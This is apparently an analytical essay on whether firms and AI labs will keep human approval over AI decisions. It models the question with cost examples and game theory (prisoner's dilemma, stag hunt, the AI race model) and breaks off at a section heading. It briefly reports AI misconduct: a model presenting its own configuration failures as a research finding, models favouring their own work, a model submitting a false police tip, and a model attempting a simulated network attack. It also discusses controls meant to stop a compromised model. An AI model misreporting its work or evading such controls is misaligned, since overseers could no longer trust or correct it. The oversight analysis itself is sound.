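Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, using 420 almost entirely different papers. The pattern was similar, with combinations of people and AI beating people alone by 0.53 and falling short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements compared the combination with AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. The analysis also includes only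 peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those of late 2026.

Both analyses measure average performance, but a reviewer who makes the average slightly worse may still prevent an occasional disaster. A lender could reasonably keep such a reviewer if the disaster were expensive enough. In the 2026 results, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although this finding is exploratory and other features of those experiments might explain it. This suggests that an agreement could work better by reserving for people the decisions they judge well than by requiring them to approve every decision.

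### Agents at work

Experiments usually involve short problems with clear answers. Office work is less tidy, and agents still fail at much of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for employees, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

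Only an informed reviewer would notice some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for firms that hope to save money by having a model check its own work.

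Epoch's tasks are few and require a lot of judgment, and its standards may be higher than many employers'. But agents also fail often on other tests of realistic work. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a ten-task test on private company code, the best agent listed succeeded in 38.8 percent of its attempts. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of simulated nine-hour workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20 percent.

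With a failure rate of 30 percent, the lender's $30 review would save money whenever a failure cost more than $167. Most firms therefore still have their own reasons to keep a reviewer for long, open-ended work, even without an agreement. Firms using the best models will be the first to be tempted to drop the reviewer, and an agreement is harder to maintain when it costs some members much more than others.

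It can also arrive quickly for a particular task. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Hong and colleagues report that the group now partly automates that step in its daily work. A bad chart does little harm and takes seconds to spot, so the task was easy to hand over. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* points out that a job contains many tasks, and automating one of them changes the job without replacing it. Firms will probably stop requiring approval one task at a time, too.

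### How much approval users give up

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on what people do when they can choose. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks permission before each action by default, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and the share exceeded 40 percent by 750 sessions. Users who are asked for permission rarely refuse. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that they approve 93 percent of requests.

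Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had largely stopped approving each step and relied instead on being able to stop the work. This makes commercial sense because approval takes time at every step, while interruptions take time only when they happen. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

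Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent of those on complex tasks, where approving every step is less practical. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether someone reviewed the work later. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where a team can usually undo a bad change. Recovering money that a bank has paid out is harder. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models.

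Rivalry between firms explains little of why individual users stopped requiring the agent to ask for approval. They did so because the requests slowed them down and the agent usually did well. An agreement between employers would have to overcome the same impatience in their staff.

### Who pays for the errors

A firm deciding whether to review its AI's decisions counts only the losses it bears. Suppose a wrongful loan refusal costs the lender $500 in lost profit and the applicant $19,500, and that reviewing a refusal costs $30 and catches 60 percent of wrongful ones. Review then saves the lender money only if more than 10 percent of refusals are wrong. If the lender bore the whole $20,000 loss, review would save it money once more than 0.25 percent were wrong. Between those two rates, the lender saves money by dropping a review that prevents more loss in total than it costs. Liability, insurance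 and customers can all shift some of the applicant's loss onto the lender.

Courts and tribunals can make a firm pay for its AI's mistakes. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot gave wrong information about a discount for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An award that small wouldn't cover much human review, but one faulty system can repeat an error thousands of times. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants aged forty and over pursue a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. Workday denies the allegation. A firm facing a claim of that size has more reason to have people check how its system decides,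 although reviewing cases one at a time may miss a bias that appears only across many of them.

Insurance usually weakens the effect of liability, because the insurer pays. Some insurers have begun to withdraw that protection. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional errors. An exclusion leaves the firm with more of the loss, so human review is worth its cost even when the AI makes fewer errors. But a blanket exclusion applies whether or not a person approved the decision. Insurers would encourage human authority more directly if they covered certain decisions only when a named person had approved them.

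Customers may also insist on dealing with people. In a Gartner survey of more than 5,700 customers in December 2023, 64 percent said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive said cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Customers mostly wanted someone to talk to, and a firm can provide that without giving the employee power to change a decision.

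### Treating a model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues for keeping control on security grounds. In an essay on October 10, 2026, he advised companies to treat every advanced model as a possible insider threat, like an employee with access to important systems who might make a mistake or be influenced by an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, quotes his main principle as "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

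Companies already check the identity of powerful employees, limit their access and log what they do. Nadella wants the same controls for AI, placed outside the model so that a faulty model cannot switch them off. An authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, and no model should check its own work. The company using the model remains responsible for what the model does, whatever the developer has promised.

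The essay followed a series of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. In one, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. An error like that is hard to include in the lender's formula, because nobody would have thought to estimate its probability or cost. Limits on access help even without such an estimate. They also slow the agent less than approval does, since a firm sets them once and the agent then works at full speed within them.

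Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice. Microsoft sells security and identity software, and his recommendation never to depend on a single model suits the company because it offers customers several. But his argument is based on each firm's own interest, so it doesn't depend on what rivals do. Its weakness, which Microsoft's draft code shares, is that it does more to support the power to stop an AI system than the power to approve its decisions.

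### The race to the top

Responsible practices may also bring in revenue or staff. Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for the pressure this puts on rivals to improve. He says the pressure from recruitment appears "almost without fail" once a few candidates have turned down Anthropic's rivals and told them why. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it works quietly and without central direction.

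Recruitment could plausibly maintain a standard without any agreement, as long as outsiders can see which companies follow it. A practice stops helping a company recruit once all its competitors have copied it. But the first company to drop the practice would then stand out, and its rivals could use that against it when hiring.

The evidence, though, comes from Amodei, who runs the company that benefits from a reputation for responsibility and is defending the decision to found it. He doesn't name the practices or the rivals, or say how many candidates passed on the message. Rivals may also have become interested for other reasons, such as an expected law or an embarrassing incident. A list of when Anthropic adopted each practice and when its competitors followed would be much more convincing.

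Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, the race to the top did not fully make up for what Anthropic gave up. The lender faces a similar calculation. At an error rate of 2 percent and a loss of $1,000 per error, reviewing 100,000 applications a year costs $1.8 million more than it saves by preventing errors. To break even, the lender's reputation for careful review would have to bring in at least that much from recruits and customers.

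### Where restraint is cheap and where it is expensive

Human approval costs almost nothing when decisions are rare, large and slow. A bank takes weeks over a $5 million loan anyway. Ten hours of an officer's time costs $600, and if the officer catches 60 percent of the errors that would lose the whole sum, the review pays for itself when such errors occur more than once in 5,000 loans. Buying a company or closing a factory is similar. Firms have little to gain by giving AI the final say over such decisions, so an agreement to reserve them for people should be easy to keep, though it would change little for now.

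Requiring human approval costs a firm the most when decisions are small, frequent and fast. Nobody can approve a card payment in the second or so that a shop allows, or consider each bid in an automated advertising auction. Firms gave these decisions to software long before today's AI, and a promise to return them to people would fail immediately. People can still set limits in advance, examine samples afterwards and stop the system, which costs far less than approving each decision.

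Agreements could do the most good for decisions whose harm falls mainly on people outside the firm, such as refusing a loan, rejecting a job applicant or denying an insurance claim. A firm may save money by dropping human review of these decisions, even when the people affected would gladly pay for it. A well-chosen rule can make firms less tempted to drop it. If the AI agent approves 70 percent of applications by itself and officers review only the refusals it proposes, the average cost of review falls from $30 to $9 per application, and the firm answers most customers within 10 minutes.

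AI companies probably lose the most by restraining the AI they use internally, because a lead in one generation of models helps a developer build the next. If its agents run experiments without waiting for approval, an hour saved now may save more hours later. The developer would also bear only part of the loss if a model it did not understand caused harm elsewhere. The lender, by contrast, gains at most the $30 a review costs plus the value of a faster answer when it skips one.

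## When keeping the agreement pays more than breaking it

Suppose two AI developers agree that a person must approve every experiment their AI agents run. Either could work faster by secretly dropping the rule. The table shows one developer's quarterly profit, in arbitrary units, depending on whether each developer keeps the rule.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the rule | 6 | 0 |
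| Firm breaks the rule | 10 | 2 |

Here a firm that breaks the agreement alone earns 10, a payoff game theorists call *T* (temptation). Each firm earns 6 if all keep the agreement (*R*, for reward) and 2 if all break it (*P*, for punishment). A firm that keeps the agreement while its rival breaks it earns nothing.

In a single quarter, a firm earns more by breaking the rule whatever its rival does. It earns 10 instead of 6 if the rival keeps the rule, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms break the rule and earn 2 each, although both could have earned 6 by keeping it. Trust does not solve the problem, because a firm gains more by breaking the rule when it is sure its rival will keep it (4) than when it expects its rival to break it (2).

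### Repeated competition

Developers compete quarter after quarter, so a firm that cheats today may lose profit later. Suppose each firm keeps the rule as long as the other does, and abandons it for good after any breach. Whether cheating is profitable then depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of profit received one quarter later.

A firm that always keeps the rule earns *R* now, δ*R* in present value next quarter, δ²*R* the quarter after, and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A firm that breaks it earns *T* once and *P* in every later quarter, for a total of *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule pays at least as well when

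*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the figures in the table, this is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. The agreement holds if each firm values next quarter's profit at least half as much as this quarter's. Ordinary firms easily meet this condition, since a company that discounts the future by 10 percent a year has a quarterly δ of about 0.98. If the rule were milder, so that breaking it brought in 7 instead of 10, a δ of 0.2 would be enough.

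If retaliation is permanent, one false accusation would end the agreement forever. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that some forgiveness can keep a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. But forgiveness also reduces the penalty for cheating. If the rival retaliates for two quarters and then returns to the agreement, δ has to be at least 0.62. If it retaliates for only one quarter, the threat doesn't deter cheating at any δ below 1, because the cheat gains 4 now and loses 4 later.

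### Slow detection and a race that may end

So far, the rival has responded after one quarter. Suppose instead that the cheat earns *T* for *k* quarters before anyone reacts. Its total profit is then *T*(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − δ) + δ<sup>k</sup>*P*/(1 − δ), and the condition for keeping the rule becomes

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If detection takes a year (*k* = 4), δ<sup>4</sup> must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.84. A firm that discounts by 10 percent a year would still comply if detection took seven years. Discounting at ordinary financial rates is therefore unlikely to destroy an agreement on its own.

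A bigger danger to the agreement is that the race may end. Let *h* be the chance in each quarter that it ends for good, perhaps because one developer gets too far ahead to catch or because a government takes over. A firm collects next quarter's profit only if the race is still on, so δ(1 − *h*) replaces δ in the formulas. Suppose a fairly impatient firm has δ = 0.9 and the detection lag is four quarters. If the race never ends, 0.9<sup>4</sup> is 0.66 and the agreement holds. If the race has a 10 percent chance of ending each quarter, the figure falls to 0.81<sup>4</sup>, or 0.43, and the agreement fails. With this lag, any *h* above about 6.6 percent breaks the agreement. If the rival could respond within one quarter, the agreement would survive an *h* of up to 44 percent. An agreement in a race that may end soon therefore depends heavily on quick detection.

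A known end date would be worse. If both firms knew that the race would end after exactly 20 quarters, neither would have a reason to comply in the last one. Complying in the nineteenth would then protect no future cooperation, so neither would have a reason to comply in that quarter either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter.

These formulas also assume that a breach does not affect who wins. Suppose the firm in front when the race ends receives a prize of 100, the race has a 10 percent chance of ending each quarter, and a breach raises the cheat's chance of being in front from 50 to 80 percent. The expected prize then adds 8 to *T* but only 5 each to *R* and *P*, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.64. Without a prize, the firm in the last example would comply even if detection took three quarters, but with the prize it would comply only if detection took two quarters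 or less. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the cheat's lead disappears once the rival responds.

Askell and colleagues expect restraint to be easier in a race with repeated decisions than in a single choice, because firms can build trust early and punish violations later. They add that very rapid AI progress may make the race more like a single choice. By that reasoning, the acceleration that led Amodei to call for pacing also makes a pacing agreement harder to keep.

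### The number of firms

Economics textbooks show the effect of numbers with a price cartel. In the standard case, *n* identical firms agree on a high price and share the profit equally. A cheat undercuts the others slightly and takes the whole market for one period, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. *T* is therefore the entire profit, *R* is 1/*n* of it and *P* is zero, so the condition becomes

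δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

The δ needed to sustain the agreement rises with the number of firms. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five, 0.83 for six (the number that signed the White House Accord), and 0.95 for twenty. Each additional member reduces every firm's share of the benefit from restraint, but not the size of the market a firm could capture by cheating.

AI fits this picture only in part. Customers do not all switch to a slightly better model overnight, and the developer of that model may lack the computers to serve them. If a cheat can attract only a share *s* of its rivals' business, the condition softens to

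δ ≥ *s*(*n* − 1)/(1 + *s*(*n* − 1))

| Firms | δ needed if all customers switch | δ needed if a tenth switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Two other differences make an AI agreement harder to sustain than a price cartel. Developers would still earn money after a pacing agreement collapsed, so the collapse would punish a cheat less than a price war does. A developer that cheats may also use its lead to build the next model sooner, while a cheat in a price cartel keeps its extra customers only as long as its price is lower. The formula is most useful for comparing agreements of different sizes, such as a pact among a few developers and one among hundreds of lenders.

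### When racing endangers the winner

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm likes nothing better than to cheat while others comply. That may not be true of a race to build AI that nobody can control, because a catastrophe would hit the winner too. Suppose that a breach by either developer, or by both, costs each of them an expected 5 units through the risk of disaster. The payoffs are now:

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival breaks the rule |
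|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the rule | 6 | −5 |
| Firm breaks the rule | 5 | −3 |

Each firm now prefers to comply if it expects its rival to comply, because it gets 6 by complying and 5 by cheating, but it still prefers to cheat if it expects its rival to cheat. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Both firms want the same outcome, so the remaining problem is assurance, since each needs enough confidence that the other will comply.

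It is possible to calculate how much. If a firm puts the probability that its rival will comply at *p*, it should comply when

6*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 5*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. If the expected loss from a race were 8 instead of 5, a probability above one-third would be enough. The more a firm fears the race, the less it has to trust its rival.

Askell and colleagues use the same inequality to identify five factors that favor cooperation. Firms are more likely to cooperate when trust (the probability *p*) is high, and when they gain a lot from restraining themselves together, lose little from doing so alone, gain little by exploiting a rival's restraint, and lose a lot if everyone races. Trust and payoffs also affect each other, because a firm that sees its rival gain from complying has more reason to expect the rival to comply.

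Close competition is dangerous because when two developers are nearly level, a small breach can change who leads, so each has more to gain by cheating and more to fear from being cheated. Liability, regulation and customers can discourage cheating by making unsafe products expensive for developers. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also profit from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety.

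Different beliefs about the danger can prevent an agreement even if the danger is real. Suppose one developer puts the expected loss from a race at 5 and the other at 1. The first is in a stag hunt, but the second sees a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating alone brings 9 and complying brings 6. Once the worried developer understands this, it has good reason to race too. Evidence that convinces the less worried developer of the risks may help the agreement more than stricter terms would.

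In a stag hunt, statements of support are limited evidence of what a developer will do. A developer that plans to race still wants its rival to hold back, because its payoff is then 5, instead of −3 if both race, so it would praise restraint whatever it planned to do. The endorsements that followed Amodei's September essay are as consistent with a prisoner's dilemma as with an assurance problem, in which each company was waiting for the others.

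Rivals can learn more from a company's sacrifices than from its signature. Anthropic gave something up by delaying pretraining for six weeks, and RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Rivals can't easily check how many people have moved, however.

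A firm can also reduce what others stand to lose. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. Askell and colleagues cite this as a possible way to avoid a harmful race between close competitors. The promise would reassure a rival more if OpenAI specified who decides which projects qualify.

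Askell and colleagues admit they simplify a good deal. They treat compliance as all or nothing, whereas real firms can invest more or less in safety, neglect it without meaning to, or disagree about whether they have broken a vague promise. They also assume that being first is valuable. In many markets it isn't, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, firms have less reason to race than they do in these tables.

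### A race with one winner

In the most influential model of an AI race, teams compete only once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting safety when μ is small.

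Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Start with teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

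*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if μ is at least *en*. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. A team that would probably lose anyway has little of its own success to risk by being careless.

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions if it is weak, because it can win only by taking more risk. When every team knows every capability, the leader needs to worry only about the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The second team would then succeed with a probability of *s* − Δ at best, whereas losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. It has no reason to overtake when *s* − Δ is no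 more than *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*. With *e* = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.25 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75 percent risk of disaster, while a leader who is ahead by 1 can take every precaution.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
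|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information about capabilities, because no team then knows that it is behind or that a rival is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

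Frontier developers are now close to the case where everyone knows every capability, since public benchmarks rank a new AI model within days of its release. Armstrong and colleagues' model of that case is not an argument against embedded evaluators or other kinds of disclosure, because it concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities and includes no agreement that a firm could break. A firm in a repeated game needs to know whether its rivals comply, and the sooner it knows, the better. An evaluator could confirm that a developer had kept to a waiting period without revealing how capable the waiting AI model was. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

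The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies and the model assumes that safety measures always slow development, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the race happens once. Its most plausible lesson is that reducing hostility between developers lowers the danger, as does making carelessness less useful for winning. Both effects appear in every version of the model.

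Later models relax some of these assumptions. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020) let companies develop AI over many rounds and copy the strategies that earn their competitors the most. In their model, if a company can win soon, careless developers can take over even when everyone would be better off with safe development. If winning takes longer, rules against risk-taking are less clearly necessary and may hold back useful work. Unlike either of these models, the AI Futures Project's model includes AI systems that speed up AI research, but it takes the policy as given, so it cannot show whether a company would follow it.

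### Firms that never sign

How quickly outsiders can take business from an agreement's members depends on what the agreement restricts. If it requires a loan officer to approve each loan, a new lender can rent the same AI model as the established lenders and approve loans without an officer, so it starts with no technical disadvantage. The members can keep human approval only as long as customers accept the higher price and the wait, or licensing rules or a lack of capital keep newcomers out.

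Developing frontier models requires much more money and computing power, so companies outside the agreement are usually some way behind. They include American as well as Chinese companies. Amazon, which did not sign the White House Accord, released the leading US open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

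Open-weight developers are particularly hard to include in an agreement. Once they publish a model, they can't recall it or enforce any limits they promised. A release can also loosen the members' own rules. OpenAI's matching clause, for example, can apply whether or not the developer of the risky system has signed an agreement.

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones in several ways. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and looks for the first public proprietary model that reached the same score. Epoch AI does something similar with its own index. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US government's Center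 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) combines benchmarks from several fields.

| What trails the US proprietary frontier | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (Chinese), December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model, same day | Raschka | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
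| Open-weight models, by length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking skills | UK AISI | 4–7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4–14) |

The newest estimates of the lag are among the shortest. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking skills through most of 2025. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking and cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that US officials and executives had until then taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead.

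A model that is slightly behind the leaders on general benchmarks can be further behind in dangerous skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models did about half the time. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. An outsider can therefore do some of the damage that the members are trying to prevent without matching the leaders.

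The lag may also be shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That is a big assumption, because closed developers tend to restore the gap with each new generation. Members of a pacing agreement would be promising to restore the gap more slowly.

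### How much delay the lag allows

Suppose outsiders are *L* months behind and keep developing at full speed, while the members slow to a fraction *f* of their usual pace. The members lose 1 − *f* months of their lead each month, so the outsiders catch up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. By then, the members have delayed their own progress by *L* months, however much they slow down. With a three-month lead, they could work at half speed for six months or at nine-tenths speed for two and a half years. Either way, they would gain three months of delay before an outsider caught up. If they wanted to keep a one-month lead, they would gain only two.

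The measures that Amodei has adopted or proposed would use up very different shares of Raschka's 93-day gap. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's pretraining delay to gain two to three days, or about 3 percent of the gap. It estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by less than the gap, but would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by more. The comparison is rough, because the lag on today's benchmarks may differ from the lag at those milestones.

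Several things could let members delay for longer. Outsiders learn from the leaders' published research and can train on the output of their models, so they may slow down when the leaders do. If outsiders slowed by half as much as members, a three-month lag would permit six months of delay. Raschka also warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer than the public one. The members' governments can also try to slow outsiders down. Anthropic attributes the democracies' substantial lead in computing power partly to US export controls on chips.

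A single company has less room to delay than the group does, because its nearest competitors are closer. Amodei, in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore calls a six-week delay "very substantial", which it may well be for Anthropic's position among its American rivals. An agreement among the US companies would remove the risk of falling behind one another, so the main limit on delay would be their lead over companies outside the agreement.

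### Domestic restraint or an international agreement

Amodei believes that restraint within the United States and its allies can achieve a lot. In September he argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." In his November essay, he added that the right choices can make the risks "very small". His plan still includes coordination with China, alongside export controls, but he proposes legislating without waiting for that coordination. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection that China will not slow down by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

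Lifland objects that Amodei seems to imply that domestic measures could make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project thinks the slowdown must last many years and therefore probably requires an international agreement. It wants a pause before negotiations, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

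The two plans overlap. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and both would use measures against China to buy time. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

Amodei's position is difficult even on his own figures. He hopes for an extra year or two, but he estimates that American models usually lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, and the lead was about three months in the latest benchmark comparison. Domestic pacing could provide the time he wants only if export controls greatly lengthened the lead, Chinese developers slowed down when American ones did, or China agreed to restrain itself. It could still help a great deal if a few extra months at the right moment were enough to find and fix a serious flaw. The AI Futures Project's argument has a different weakness, since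 it depends on China's willingness to make a deal and on an estimate no one can yet check of how long alignment will take.

The evidence on that willingness is mixed. According to an article in Lawfare, China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips available to them. Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese semiconductors, which would make China less vulnerable to export controls later. A country that cared only about having the best models soon would have bought the chips. The decision shows that Beijing will accept slower progress for its own strategic reasons, but not whether it would do so for the sake of an agreement with Washington.

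Lawfare also notes that more than 700 generative AI models had completed China's compulsory filing by the end of 2025. Beijing can therefore already hold back a product's release, and could use that power to enforce an agreement on its own companies. The US government has no comparable power over the companies that signed the Accord.

The policy institute IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Neither country would have to slow down yet. These preparations would be useful to Amodei if domestic pacing reached the limit set by the lag, and the AI Futures Project would need them from the start.

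## How breaches are detected, and how human control becomes nominal

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the other members find out about it. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) identifies this dependence on detection as the main reason price cartels fail. Members enforce a price agreement mostly by detecting breaches, because rivals match a price cut once they know about it, and the cheat loses its advantage.

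Rivals rarely see a secret price cut. They see only that they are losing customers, which can also happen when no one is cheating. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the problem to a dice game. A player who should lose about 15 rounds in 50 will lose 20 about 8 percent of the time with a fair die, so 20 losses prove little. But a player who loses 400 rounds in 1,000, when about 300 would be expected, can be practically certain that the die is loaded.

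Customers may also talk. If *p* is the chance that a rival hears about any one price cut, the chance that it hears about at least one of *n* cuts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each customer's price cut has a 1 percent chance of being discovered, a firm that cuts its price for 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is almost certain. Stigler therefore expected cartels to hold together better when they sell to many small buyers than when they sell to a few large ones.

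Having many customers does less to expose breaches of an agreement on human control than breaches of a price agreement, because a buyer knows what price it paid but a loan applicant can't tell whether an officer read the file. If one in a million applicants whose files go unread finds out and complains, a lender that secretly stops reading 100,000 applications a year has less than a 10 percent chance of being exposed in a given year.

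### Four promises, from most to least visible

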